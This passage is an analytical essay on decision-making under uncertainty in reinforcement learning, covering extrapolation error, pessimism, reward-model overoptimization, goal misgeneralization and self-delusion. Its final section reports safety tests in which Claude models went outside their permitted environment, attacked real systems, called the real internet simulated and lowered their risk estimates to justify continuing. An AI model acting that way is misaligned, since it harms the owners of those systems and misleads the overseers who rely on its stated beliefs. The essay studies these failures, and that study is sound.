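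Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, named this problem extrapolation error. They proved that when values are stored in a table, Q-learning from a fixed dataset finds the best policy for a slightly different world, where any action missing from the data ends the episode and gives a reward equal to its initial value in the table. That arbitrary initial value therefore serves as the estimate of the action's return.

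### Three datasets for a hopping robot

Fujimoto and colleagues tested how much damage this does with Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. They used DDPG, an algorithm that trains a policy towards the actions its critic rates highest. One DDPG agent gathered the data by acting, and another learned from the data without ever acting itself. They compared three datasets:

- **Final buffer:** everything an agent experienced in a million steps of training, with a lot of random noise added to its actions for variety.
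- **Concurrent:** the experience of an agent still in training, which both agents learned from at the same time.
- **Imitation:** a million steps by a fully trained agent.

The passive agent, which could not act, did much worse in all three cases than the agent that gathered the data. The concurrent test is the most informative because both agents used the same algorithm on the same data, but the passive agent did worse in every trial. The acting agent tried the movements it overrated and recorded the results, while the passive agent could not test its own mistaken preferences this way.

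In the imitation test, the agent was trained only on expert behaviour but quickly learned to act differently, because its critic gave high values to movements the expert never made. Its value estimates then diverged, much as in the speed example. A follow-up on Atari games, *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019), found that the standard algorithms of the time did worse than the policy that produced the data. The algorithms that did best also had stable value estimates.

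### Keeping to the data, or penalizing what lies beyond

The most direct remedy is to restrict the agent to actions in the data. If the delivery robot considers only the logged speed, its value estimates are 8, 15.2, 21.7 and so on, approaching the correct 80. Fujimoto and colleagues proved that in a deterministic world, this kind of Q-learning does at least as well as the policy that gathered the data, from any state in the data.

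Exact repetition is impossible when actions are continuous, so the practical algorithm, BCQ, trains a generative model to propose actions like those in the data. A second network adjusts each proposal slightly, and the algorithm takes the one the critic rates highest. BCQ reduces to imitation with one proposal and no adjustment, and to ordinary Q-learning with unlimited proposals and adjustments. It matched or beat the data-gathering policy on every task. It also did much better than an expert who acted at random 30 per cent of the time, because the critic's values separated the expert's good actions from the random ones.

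Conservative Q-Learning (CQL) instead lets the agent consider any action but lowers the values of those it favours more than the data do. In addition to the usual error, the training loss contains a penalty $\alpha$ times the difference between the average value of the policy's actions and that of the logged actions. If each action had its own entry in a table, its value would settle at

$$Q(s,a) = \text{target} - \alpha\left(\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_D(a \mid s)} - 1\right),$$

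where $\pi_D(a \mid s)$ is the action's frequency in the data. Say that earlier robots crossed the footbridge on 5 per cent of trips and took the road on the rest, while the new policy would cross it half the time. With $\alpha = 1$, the footbridge loses 9 points and the road gains about 0.5. The average value of the policy's own choices falls by about 4.3. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) proves that, under some conditions, the learned value of a policy is no higher than its true value.

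A third approach estimates how uncertain each value is and subtracts a penalty that grows with the uncertainty. The uncertainty estimate can use the number of trials or an ensemble, which is a group of networks trained separately on the same data. The networks give similar values where the data constrain them and tend to give different values elsewhere. CQL and uncertainty penalties are both forms of pessimism, which means lowering a value estimate in proportion to how poorly the data support it.

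Pessimism greatly reduces how much data an agent needs. An agent that doesn't adjust its estimates for uncertainty can be misled by an error about any policy it considers, so the guarantees for such agents require data on all of them. According to *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025), a pessimistic agent can compete with any single policy that the data cover well, even if they include little about the others.

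### The bottleneck with a billion examples

With these remedies available, researchers began to ask what else limits offline learning. *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* (2024) concluded that the critic was often good enough, and that performance was limited by the difficulty of turning its values into a policy and by unfamiliar states at test time.

Newer work attributes failures to long tasks. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) gave four standard methods up to a billion recorded steps each, a thousand times the usual amount. No method solved all four simulated robot tasks, and every method failed completely at the hardest, which involved moving many cubes. Networks with 591 million parameters helped on some tasks but did not solve the problem. Shortening the chain of value estimates did help, for example by adding up several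 recorded rewards before bootstrapping.

Xu, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning*, show why length matters so much. When the policy and the world are deterministic, the error in a state's value is exactly the sum of the small errors at every later step. If those errors are random and roughly independent, the typical error at the start of a task with $H$ steps is

$$\sqrt{H \times L},$$

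where $L$ is the average squared error per step, which is what training minimizes. With a loss of 0.01, the starting value is off by about 1 in a task of 100 steps and by about 10 in a task of 10,000. Errors that all point the same way add up faster, to 10 and 1,000. So a low training loss can go with badly wrong values.

Adding up recorded rewards over several steps shortens the chain, but the sum also includes the rewards from any bad actions along the way. Xu and colleagues' method therefore adds recorded rewards only as long as the critic's value for each recorded action is at least as high as its value for the best of several alternatives sampled from a model of the data. The method outperformed those that use a fixed number of steps, although most of its targets spanned only one or a few steps.

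Untried actions are still a problem. Park and colleagues avoided it by using data with good coverage and removing goals that might require unfamiliar behaviour, so that they could study task length separately. In *Test-Time Gradient Guidance of Flow Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), one way of following the critic's gradient led to the actions furthest from the data, which the critic rated highly but which performed badly. *Decoupling Policy Extraction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that training a policy on a critic amplifies the critic's errors. It recommends letting an imitator propose actions and the critic choose among them, which is close to BCQ's original idea. *Offline RL with Hierarchical Action Chunking* (2026) describes how untried actions and task length compound each other, because errors about untried actions bias the targets and the bias accumulates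 over the length of the task.

### Over-optimized reward models

Reward models for chatbots have the same weakness. As developers optimize a chatbot against a reward model, the chatbot starts to write answers unlike any in the comparisons used to train the reward model.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how optimizing against a learned reward model affects the true reward. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its scores as the true reward. They trained smaller reward models on its comparisons of pairs of answers, then optimized against these smaller models, either by reinforcement learning or by sampling $n$ answers and keeping the one with the highest predicted reward. The predicted reward kept rising, while the true reward rose at first and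 then fell.

For the sampling method, the true reward followed

$$R = d\,(\alpha - \beta d),$$

where $d$ is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the new answers' probabilities have moved from the original model's. The divergence is $\ln n - (n-1)/n$. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.3$, for example, the true reward peaks at 0.83 when the model picks the best of about 43 answers, and is back to zero at about 180,000. Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted those for up to 60,000.

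The fall cannot be explained by independent, normally distributed noise like that in the robot's ten estimates in the previous section, because a higher score would still mean a higher true reward on average. The true reward can fall only if the errors follow a different distribution or get worse as the answers move away from the data.

With more comparisons, the true reward peaked higher and fell less afterward. Penalizing the language model for drifting from its starting point made training stop earlier but did not improve the true reward at a given distance from that point. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similar rise and fall in methods that train on comparisons without a separate reward model. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that the problem persists across current training methods.

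In the newest measurements, extra data helped only slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a 70-billion-parameter model as the true reward and trained smaller reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable gain in true reward grew roughly in line with $\sqrt{\ln M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. This quantity rises only from 2.5 to 3.6 as $M$ grows 500-fold over that range. Their theory implies that developers should let the model being optimized drift further only in proportion to $\ln M$.

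One step in their proof bears on expectable consequentialism. If the predicted reward of each answer were its expected true reward given all the comparisons, then the average predicted reward would equal the average true reward for any policy that chooses on the basis of those comparisons. Optimizing the prediction, however strongly, could not lower the average true reward. So a growing gap between predicted and true reward is a sign that the reward model's scores are not expected values given the evidence.

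Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, extend the worry to much more capable agents. They call an objective consequentialist if it scores only outcomes. They prove that, under certain conditions, an agent that fully understands its environment and maximizes a fixed, imperfect consequentialist objective will tend to cause a catastrophe. Random behaviour is harmless under the same conditions, because it takes skill to reach the extreme outcomes where the objective is wrong. Limiting the agent's abilities by the right amount prevents the catastrophe and still produces something valuable.

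The agent in this proof treats its objective as a complete and correct description of what is good. An agent could instead treat the objective as evidence about the true reward and maximize the expected true reward given that evidence. On average, it would do at least as well as an agent that acted at random, since acting at random is one of its options. This assumes that its initial probabilities are sound, which is a demanding assumption. But it suggests that the danger comes from mistaking an estimate of the reward for the true reward, which expectable consequentialism does not recommend.

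### Pessimistic reward models

Developers can apply pessimism to rewards too, usually by training several reward models and combining their scores. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive the common ways of combining them from one idea. An imagined adversary may shift probability towards low rewards but pays a price $\beta$ for departing from the original beliefs. The worst it can do is to reduce the reward to

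$$\tilde r = -\beta \ln \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big].$$

If the penalty for changes is very high, the adversary changes nothing and $\tilde r$ is the plain average. If the penalty is close to zero, $\tilde r$ is the lowest score from any model. For a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the formula becomes $\mu - \sigma^2/(2\beta)$, which is the mean minus an uncertainty penalty.

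Suppose eight reward models give an answer a score of 2 and two give it −3. The average is 1 and the minimum is −3. At $\beta = 0.25$, the exact formula gives about −2.6. The more convenient formula for normal distributions gives −7, so its penalty can be more pessimistic than the worst case it is meant to guard against.

An ensemble also cannot detect a mistake that all its members make, and *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) notes that all members share some failures even when they were pretrained differently. Caution in one stage of training does not guarantee safety in the next, either. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that keeping a reasoning model closer to its starting point during offline training can make it exploit its reward more during later online training.

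### 3,600 trials against four

An agent has tried a familiar action 3,600 times, with an average return of 5, and a rare action four times, with an average return of 7. Individual returns have a standard deviation of 6. The standard error of each average is 6 divided by the square root of the number of trials, or 0.1 for the familiar action and 3 for the rare one.

A pessimistic agent that subtracts one standard error gets 4.9 for the familiar action and 4.0 for the rare one, so it chooses the familiar action. If the agent also knows that the true values of such actions are normally distributed with a mean of 5 and a variance of 1, Bayes' rule gives the four trials a weight of 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1. The expected value of the rare action is then 5 + 0.1 × 2 = 5.2. The expected value of the familiar action stays at 5.0, so an agent that maximizes expected value chooses the rare action.

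| Rule | Familiar action | Rare action |
|---|---|---|
| Average so far | 5.0 | 7.0 |
| Average minus one standard error | 4.9 | 4.0 |
| Expected value | 5.0 | 5.2 |

An agent that compares averages makes the same choice as the one that maximizes expected value, but its estimate of 7 is too high. The pessimistic agent accepts an expected value 0.2 lower to avoid an action with little data. This does not correct the overestimate any more thoroughly than Bayes' rule does.

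Pessimism arguably abandons expectable consequentialism. If the rare action might cause a disaster, a low reward for disasters already lowers its expected value, and the pessimist subtracts more for not knowing what the action would do. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) explains that many offline methods do this openly by choosing the policy with the best return in the worst world consistent with the data, instead of the best average return over all such worlds. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) defends pessimism as rational for anyone averse to uncertainty, but expectable consequentialism does not include that aversion. Pessimism is closer to the rule under which Smith's doctor Harry would avoid the worst possible loss.

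The loss from pessimism grows if the agent can keep learning after training. Say a known action gives a reward of 0.5 each time, while an untried one is equally likely to be good, giving 0.8, or bad, giving 0.2. For a single choice, the two have the same expected reward. Now suppose an agent has 100 choices, and trying the unknown action ten times is enough to tell which kind it is. If the agent does this and then uses the better action, it collects 80 if the unknown action is good and 2 + 45 = 47 if it is bad, or 63.5 on average, compared with 50 for never trying it. A sufficiently pessimistic agent never tries it. *Bayesian Regret Minimization in Offline Bandits* (Petrik, Tennenholtz and Ghavamzadeh, 2023) argues that penalizing uncertainty can also increase the gap between what an agent gets from a single choice and what it could have got, because uncertain actions may turn out very well.

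The alternative is to read pessimism as a decision procedure justified by expected value. A real agent is not given the mean and variance of its untried actions' values. If it maximizes raw guesses, it ends up like the robot that drives at 10, and a crude penalty is far better. Maximizing expected value can also favor caution. If similar actions averaged below about 4.8 instead of 5, the agent in the example would do best to choose the familiar action.

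Whether untried actions are likely to be bad depends a good deal on who gathered the data. If experts never take an action, there is probably a reason, whereas an action missing from random behaviour may be excellent. In *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021) analysed choices among actions with different amounts of data. Pessimistic, neutral and optimistic rules are about equally good in the worst case, and no rule is best in every environment. But pessimism does well whenever the data cover at least one good action thoroughly. For optimism to do well, the data must cover every bad action the agent might otherwise choose, which is much rarer when there are many actions.

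Pessimism is better tested against an attempt to average over the possible worlds than against raw guesses. Beating raw guesses cannot settle the dispute, since expected value would beat them too. Ni and colleagues built NEUBAY, an agent that attempts this averaging by training in an ensemble of learned models of the world and adapting to what it observes when it acts. On 33 datasets it was about as good as the leading pessimistic methods, and it set new records on seven. On the more realistic tasks, it did best with low-quality data, as one would expect if pessimism is a useful assumption only when the data are good.

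So the same formula can fit either view, depending on why the designer subtracts a standard error. Subtracting it because untried actions have usually gone badly is a rough way to estimate expected value, but a designer who would subtract it even knowing that the 5.2 was correct has adopted a different criterion.

### Don's evidence

This still leaves open what is expectable for an agent with no evidence. Don, who gave his sister rotten meat, is close to being such an agent. Suppose a harmless dinner is worth 1, an illness −20, and giving her nothing 0. Serving the meat then has a positive expected value if the probability of illness is below 1 in 21, or about 4.8 per cent. Don seems to have no evidence about that probability.

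Don might treat "she gets ill" and "she does not" as equally likely, and so refuse to serve the meat. But if he distinguished falling ill tonight from falling ill tomorrow, the same method would make illness twice as likely as good health. Either that method or assuming the worst would also stop him from ever serving an unfamiliar fruit. Or he might reason from the food he knows, which has hardly ever made anyone ill, and serve the meat with confidence. A network does something similar when it carries over values from familiar actions to unfamiliar ones. Don does not know that rot matters, so he cannot tell that his experience of fresh meat is a poor guide.

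If that is all he has to go on, an expectable consequentialist should say that serving the meat was right, although it made his sister ill. But Don may have evidence he hasn't used. If he has never seen anyone serve meat that looks and smells like this, that is some evidence against serving it, just as an action's absence from an expert's data is. He can also ask Carol. If asking lowers the return by 0.1 and she answers truthfully, it is worth asking once the probability of illness exceeds 0.5 per cent, so a slight suspicion is enough, even if Don doesn't know how dangerous the meat is.

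A single network returns one number for fresh meat and one for rotten meat, with no indication of whether either is reliable. Disagreement among the members of an ensemble can provide one. Ni and colleagues trained an ensemble with plenty of data on one action and none on another, and its members disagreed roughly ten times as much over the second. An agent can use such disagreement to avoid an action, try it cautiously or ask somebody, and expected value can favour any of these, depending on the stakes. If the agent has no such signal and no relevant data, its "expected value" for the action comes from how its designers built the network and set its starting weights. It is hard to call that number evidence-relative, because different starting weights would have produced a different number from the same evidence.

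## When the training distribution differs from the agent's evidence

Even an error-free critic averages returns over the training distribution, which is the situations the agent meets in training, weighted by how often each occurs. Designers choose those frequencies. Once the agent is in use, its observations may be evidence for quite different frequencies, and its policy may have no way to take these into account.

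### A robot in a colder town

Suppose the delivery robot learned in a simulator with the ice and frost probabilities of the earlier example, so it crosses the footbridge on clear mornings and takes the road on frosty ones. Its owner then sends it to a colder town, where the bridge is icy on half the days instead of one in five. On a clear morning there, the probability of ice is 11 per cent instead of 3, so the footbridge is worth 6 instead of about 8.2. The road is still worth 8, which makes it the better choice, but the robot still crosses the bridge.

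If $w$ stands for the hidden situation and $o$ for what the agent observes, the best policy in training acts as if its beliefs were

$$p_{\text{train}}(w \mid o) \propto p_{\text{train}}(w)\, p(o \mid w).$$

This is Bayes' rule with the training frequencies as the prior, the probabilities assigned before an observation. The robot didn't choose this prior based on evidence, and its designers may not have either. They might have put ice in the simulator every second day just to give the robot more practice. In the milder town, that robot would take the road on clear mornings and lose about 0.2 each time.

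An expectable consequentialist can accept that agents do not choose their priors, as long as the prior is reasonable and the agent revises it when evidence comes in. People get their priors from evolution and upbringing, and Bayes' rule cannot work without one. The robot in the colder town fails to revise its prior because its policy takes only today's view of the yard as input, even though its camera has recorded the earlier mornings. In the simulator it saw frost on 34 per cent of mornings, but now it sees frost on 55 per cent. If it considered the two climates equally likely at first, 17 frosty mornings out of 30 should make it about 96 per cent sure that it is in the colder one.

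Crossing on a clear morning is still the best choice by the simulator's standard, but it is wrong given the robot's evidence, if that evidence includes a month of its own recordings. Giving the policy a memory would not be enough to fix this. In a simulator where the climate never varies, past mornings don't help predict today's conditions, so training would never teach the robot to use them.

### A map the robot cannot read

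A problem can remain even when the frequencies match perfectly. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme et al., 2021) describes a robot that has to find the otters in a zoo. It can look through the windows of all the enclosures, which works 95 per cent of the time, or follow a hand-drawn map that shows exactly where the otters are. In the zoos used for training, the robot can learn to read every map correctly, so following the map is the best policy. In new zoos from the same distribution, it may misread the map. If it does so more than 5 per cent of the time, it should look through the windows instead.

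The map gives the location, so nothing in this problem is hidden in the usual sense. But a robot that has seen only a few maps cannot reliably read the location from it. The robot is like Don, who could see the rot but did not know what it meant. So when we judge the robot's choice, we should not count everything a perfect reader could infer from the map as part of its evidence.

Ghosh and colleagues make this precise with what they call an epistemic POMDP. A POMDP is a partially observable Markov decision process, and "epistemic" refers to uncertainty that comes from lack of knowledge. The hidden state here is the identity of the world itself. Given the training data $D$, many worlds $M$ remain possible, for example worlds in which the same squiggle on a map means different things. Each episode begins by drawing one of these worlds according to its probability given the data. The agent then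 acts in that world without being told which one it is. A policy's value is

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{M \sim p(M \mid D)}\big[J_M(\pi)\big],$$

where $J_M(\pi)$ is its expected return in world $M$. Ghosh and colleagues prove that this equals the policy's expected return after training, provided that the real world was drawn from the prior used to compute $p(M \mid D)$. This is very close to expectable consequentialism, with the training data counted as part of the agent's evidence. Ordinary training instead finds the best policy for the training situations alone.

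### Guessing again after a mistake

The difference is clear in a guessing task. An agent sees a picture of a piece of clothing and has to name the item. A wrong answer gives a reward of −1 and the agent tries again with the same picture, while a correct answer gives a reward of 0 and ends the episode.

Suppose that, given its training, the agent should consider a new picture 60 per cent likely to show a shirt, 30 per cent a coat and 10 per cent a dress. It says "shirt" and is wrong. That rules out the shirt, so the probability of a coat rises to 0.3/0.4 = 0.75 and that of a dress to 0.1/0.4 = 0.25. The agent should now say "coat", but a policy that depends only on the picture repeats "shirt", because the picture has not changed.

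With unlimited attempts, working by elimination takes 0.5 wrong guesses on average. An agent without memory cannot eliminate anything, so its best option is to guess at random, with probabilities proportional to the square roots of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. This keeps it from getting stuck but raises the average to about 1.7:

| Policy | Wrong guesses on average |
|---|---|
| Most likely label first, then by elimination | 0.5 |
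| Most likely label first, then at random among all three | 1.2 |
| At random every time, by square roots | 1.7 |
| At random every time, by the probabilities themselves | 2.0 |
| Most likely label every time | no limit |

The policy in the last row guesses correctly on its first attempt in 60 per cent of cases and never guesses correctly in the others. If the episode ends after 20 attempts, the policy makes 8 wrong guesses on average.

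Ghosh and colleagues ran this task with ten kinds of clothing and a limit of 20 attempts. They trained DQN, the Atari algorithm, on 10,000 pictures. The training data included every possible answer to each picture, so the agent had experience of wrong answers. On new pictures it either got the label right at once or repeated the same mistake. An agent that guessed at random after its first mistake did better, and so did one that worked by elimination, although all three did equally well on the training pictures. DQN could get the highest return in training without learning to change its answer after a mistake, because a network that labels every training picture correctly never makes a first mistake.

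The same paper shows that a policy can be optimal in nearly every possible world and still be a bad choice. Suppose an action yields a reward of 1 in 99 out of 100 worlds that fit the data and −200 in the remaining one. Always taking it is optimal in those 99 worlds, but it averages −1.01 per step across all 100. Doing nothing averages 0, and tossing a coin between the two averages about −0.5. Conversely, the best policy on the evidence may not be optimal in any possible world, as with Jill's choice of the second-best drug.

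Computing the probability of every possible world is infeasible for complicated problems, so Ghosh and colleagues proposed a substitute called LEEP. It trains four policies on different random samples of the training levels and penalizes each for departing from a combined policy. For each action, the combined policy takes the highest probability that any of the four assigns to it, then rescales these values to add up to 1. If one policy gives turning left a probability of 90 per cent and another gives turning right 90 per cent, the combined policy gives the two actions equal probability. The agent therefore acts consistently where the four policies agree and varies its actions where they don't.

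Experiments compared LEEP with PPO on four video games from Procgen, a collection of games that generate new levels automatically. After training on 200 levels, LEEP scored clearly higher on new levels of three games and about the same on the fourth. With only 50 levels of a maze game, further training made PPO, but not LEEP, worse on new levels, and PPO eventually did worse than the random policy it had started from.

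The method still depends on the designers' choices. All four policies learn from samples of the same levels, so if every level shares some accidental feature, resampling cannot reveal that the feature is accidental. The theorem has a similar limitation, because it assumes a correct prior over worlds. The question of where the probabilities come from then applies to worlds instead of situations.

### Agents that learn to update

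An agent with memory can learn much of what ordinary training misses if it trains on many different tasks. This is called meta-learning, because the agent learns how to learn each new task from what it sees there. Meta-learning is the best case for treating a trained agent as one that acts on its evidence.

Suppose a network sees the first few flips of a coin and has to predict the next one. In training, each sequence comes from a new coin, and the coins' chances of landing heads are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Among training sequences that begin with three heads, the fourth flip is heads 80 per cent of the time. To make the best predictions, the network only has to learn how often each outcome follows the flips it has seen. A Bayesian who started with an even spread of chances and updated on three heads would also arrive at 80 per cent, so the network can match the Bayesian's predictions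 without anyone programming Bayes' rule into it.

*Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) compared networks trained in this way with exact Bayesian solutions on prediction tasks and bandit tasks, in which an agent chooses repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs. The networks behaved much like the Bayes-optimal agents. Their internal workings were also similar, in that each system could approximately simulate the other. Further training also leaves an already Bayes-optimal agent unchanged. A delivery robot with memory, trained in both mild and cold towns, could learn in this way to count frosty mornings.

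This is stronger evidence for the analogy with expectable consequentialism than a high return alone, because the network carries something like a belief state from one step to the next. But its predictions are optimal only for the distribution of tasks in training. If half of the training coins land heads 40 per cent of the time and the other half 60 per cent, then after three heads the best estimate of the chance of another is only about 55 per cent. If the coin actually lands heads 95 per cent of the time, a perfect Bayesian with this training distribution as its prior would still never predict more than 60 per cent, however many heads it saw, because its prior gives every other kind of coin zero probability. A real network might do better or worse, since sequences like this hardly ever came up in training, which therefore did little to determine its response to them.

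Such an agent also has no special response to situations where it lacks knowledge. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) points out that Bayes-optimal agents act in new situations as if the uncertainty were known. The paper changes the training procedure to make agents sensitive to risk and to ambiguity, so that they act differently where they lack knowledge. Tests on simple decision problems confirmed the effect. Ambiguity aversion, like pessimism, goes beyond what expectable consequentialism requires. But even an agent that only maximizes expected value benefits from recognizing that it lacks knowledge, because stopping to find out more may then be worthwhile.

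Language models are trained on a much wider range of tasks. To predict text well, they have to work out what kind of document they are reading from its opening, which is similar to working out the bias of a coin. After this training, they can pick up a new rule from a few examples in a prompt. A modern coding agent can also see its failed attempts and will usually try something else, unlike the DQN agent, which sees only its pictures.

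How close this comes to Bayesian updating depends on the training. In 2023, Allan Raventós and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to infer linear relationships from noisy examples. Networks trained on few relationships behaved as if no others existed, but those trained on enough of them also did well on new ones, as if they had started from a prior over all such relationships. Behaving this way is not Bayes-optimal for the training tasks, but it is much more useful outside them.

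Full-size language models have not done as well on strict tests. A Bayesian agent's current forecast must equal the average of the forecasts it expects to make after seeing more data, since otherwise it could improve the forecast now. In 2024, Fabian Falck and colleagues reported that several language models violated this condition. Models have become far more capable since then, but a 2026 case discussed below suggests that greater capability does not guarantee consistent updating.

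### The coin and the wall

An agent's evidence can also leave open which outcomes are good. Langosco and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to play CoinRun, a Procgen game in which a character starts at the left end of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. The only reward is 10 for reaching the coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall. When the researchers then moved it to random places, the agent still made its way skilfully to the end of the level but often missed the coin.

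This is called goal misgeneralization because the agent keeps its skills but uses them for the wrong goal. The reward was correct throughout, but "get the coin" and "get to the wall" earned the same return in every training level, so training could not favour one over the other. Training likewise could not separate Turner's red object from the goal it marked.

People find the mistake obvious because they know what coins are for in video games. The agent had no such knowledge, and its evidence did not favor either the coin or the wall as the goal. An agent that took both possibilities seriously could pick up the coin first and, if the level did not end, carry on to the wall.

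Suppose the wall is 100 steps away, the coin can be reached after 55, and fetching it adds five steps to the trip to the wall. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the detour lowers the return by about 0.18 if the wall is the real goal. If the coin is the real goal, the detour yields about 5.75 and going straight to the wall yields nothing. So fetching the coin is worthwhile if there is more than a 3 per cent chance that it is the goal. This applies the epistemic POMDP strategy of trying one possibility and then the next to goals. Going straight past the coin makes sense only if the agent is almost certain that the wall is the goal, and nothing it saw in training supports that certainty.

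More varied training helps. Langosco and colleagues found that the agent missed the coin less often when more of the training levels had it in a random place. Shah and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, replicated the failure and found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find them anywhere in the level, because that was enough variety to distinguish reaching the coin from reaching the wall.

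This remedy requires designers to anticipate the ambiguity. *CoinRun* (2023) tries another approach, in which an agent keeps learning in the new levels without any information about reward there. The agent ended up going for the coin. It could learn from the new levels that the coin and the wall are separate things, but not which of them determined the reward, so its preference for the coin must have come from assumptions built into the method.

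In another of Shah and colleagues' examples, an agent learns to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent kept following, even though it could observe that it was losing reward. Following had always worked in training, so the agent had never needed to treat a fall in reward as a sign that it should stop. By an evidence-relative standard, this failure would be more clearly wrong than missing the coin, because here the agent had evidence of its mistake and did not respond to it.

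### Actions mistaken for evidence

An agent can also mistake its own actions for evidence about the task. Ortega and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, call this a delusion and analyse it in sequence models used as agents. A sequence model predicts the next item in a series. Engineers can turn one into an agent by training it on records of what experts saw and did, and letting it carry out whatever action it predicts next.

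Suppose a delivery robot that cannot see the yard learns from records of human drivers. The drivers listened to ice reports on the radio, but the records don't include those reports. The drivers crossed the footbridge on every dry day but on only one icy day in a hundred, when they missed the report. Since the bridge is icy one day in five, the robot learns to head for it at random about 80 per cent of the time. One day it heads for the bridge and notices a sheen on the planks. If the sheen is as good a sign of ice as frost in the yard, the probability of ice is about 53 per cent, and the robot ought to turn back.

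But in the records, people who headed for the bridge nearly always knew it was dry. If the robot treats its own choice like one of theirs, it concludes that the bridge is almost certainly safe before it looks at the planks. After seeing the sheen, it still puts the probability of ice at only about 1 per cent.

The two calculations differ by one factor. Let $\pi_E(a \mid w)$ be the probability that an expert takes action $a$ when the hidden situation is $w$. The deluded agent uses

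$$p(w \mid a, o) \propto p(w)\,\pi_E(a \mid w)\,p(o \mid w, a),$$

while the correct calculation for an action the agent chose itself is

$$p(w \mid \text{do}(a), o) \propto p(w)\,p(o \mid w, a).$$

The notation $\text{do}(a)$ marks the action as an intervention, which the agent brought about rather than observed. An expert's action carries information about what the expert knew, but the robot's action carries no such information because the robot had not heard the radio. If the experts knew nothing that the agent does not, $\pi_E(a \mid w)$ is the same in every possible situation and cancels out. Ortega and colleagues find that conditioning on actions is harmless when there are no hidden factors of this kind, which they expect to be true in many practical settings.

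They also show how to remove the error through training. For observations, the agent learns to predict what actually happened. For actions, the teacher indicates what an expert would have done in the situation the agent has reached, even though the agent did something else. Reinforcement learning on the agent's own actions can also help, because those actions depend only on what the agent has observed and so provide no further evidence about the hidden situation.

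This is worse than the imitation gap alone, because the agent acts at random and then proceeds as if it had a reason. A language model that guesses somebody's date of birth may do the same. People who write down an exact date have usually looked it up, so the model may continue as if it had looked up its guess.

### When everything in training was a simulation

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes safety tests in which something similar may have happened with much higher stakes. Claude models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they had access by mistake and took harmful actions against real systems. Two of the models repeatedly described the real internet as simulated.

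Anthropic then showed fresh copies of one model, Claude Mythos 5, the individual pieces of evidence that the model had encountered, without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79 per cent of these pieces to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had said so about 1 per cent of them. It could therefore interpret the evidence, but it rarely did so in context.

Anthropic suggests that its models may tend to assume they are in a simulation when they are unsure, because many of their training environments are simulated. That would be a clear case of the training distribution acting as a prior. In about 0.025 per cent of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest behaviour on the ground that a website was not real, which was true in training.

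However, a strong prior alone does not explain the incident. Suppose a model starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 in favour of a simulation, and each independent sign of reality is twice as likely in a real environment as in a simulated one. Ten such signs bring the odds to about even, and twenty make reality about 1,000 times as likely as a simulation. Mythos 5 saw far more than twenty. Its evidence could leave the odds unchanged only if the simulation were good enough to produce the same signs. The other model concluded that it was inside a complete replica of the internet, but it is hard to see how training could have made such a replica likely, since nobody builds them.

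The models' own earlier actions seem to have affected how they read the evidence. In one experiment, Anthropic inserted a reminder of which systems Mythos 5 was allowed to touch. The model stopped in 90 per cent of replays when the reminder came immediately before its next turn, but in 40 per cent when three of its own turns came in between. The delusions that Ortega and colleagues describe would produce this pattern if the model treated having continued as evidence that continuing was acceptable. The experiment does not establish that mechanism, and Anthropic found no single root cause.

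It is also unclear whether the model believed what it said. At one point in the transcript, clearer signs that the target was real raised the share of replays in which the model said the target might be real from about 11 to 88 per cent. The model went outside its permitted environment in about 45 per cent of replays whether or not the signs were clearer. Only an explicit statement that the system was on the public internet reliably stopped it from following its original plan.

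Even if the model sincerely thought a simulation was more likely, its doubt should have affected its decision. If finishing the exercise is worth 1 and attacking a real system is worth −100, an attack has a negative expected value once the probability that the system is real exceeds about 1 per cent. In a follow-up exchange, Mythos 5 put that probability at 5 per cent. When asked why it was continuing, it lowered its estimate to between 1 and 2 per cent, or less, although it had learned nothing new about the target. An agent that adjusts its probabilities to suit its plans can satisfy a belief-relative standard whatever it does, which is a good reason to judge its actions by its evidence instead.

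Changing the training distribution helped, as it did with the coin in the last fifth of the level. Anthropic trained a version of Mythos 5 on a wider range of tasks designed to teach appropriate limits, including impossible tasks that rewarded the model only for accepting failure. Its average score for biased reasoning, on a scale from 1 to 10 where 1 is best, was about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the version that Anthropic released. In simulated versions of the incident, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 per cent of runs, and two newer models did so in about a third. The newer models did so only after stating that the environment was simulated. They were correct, so the results don't establish how they would behave on the real internet.
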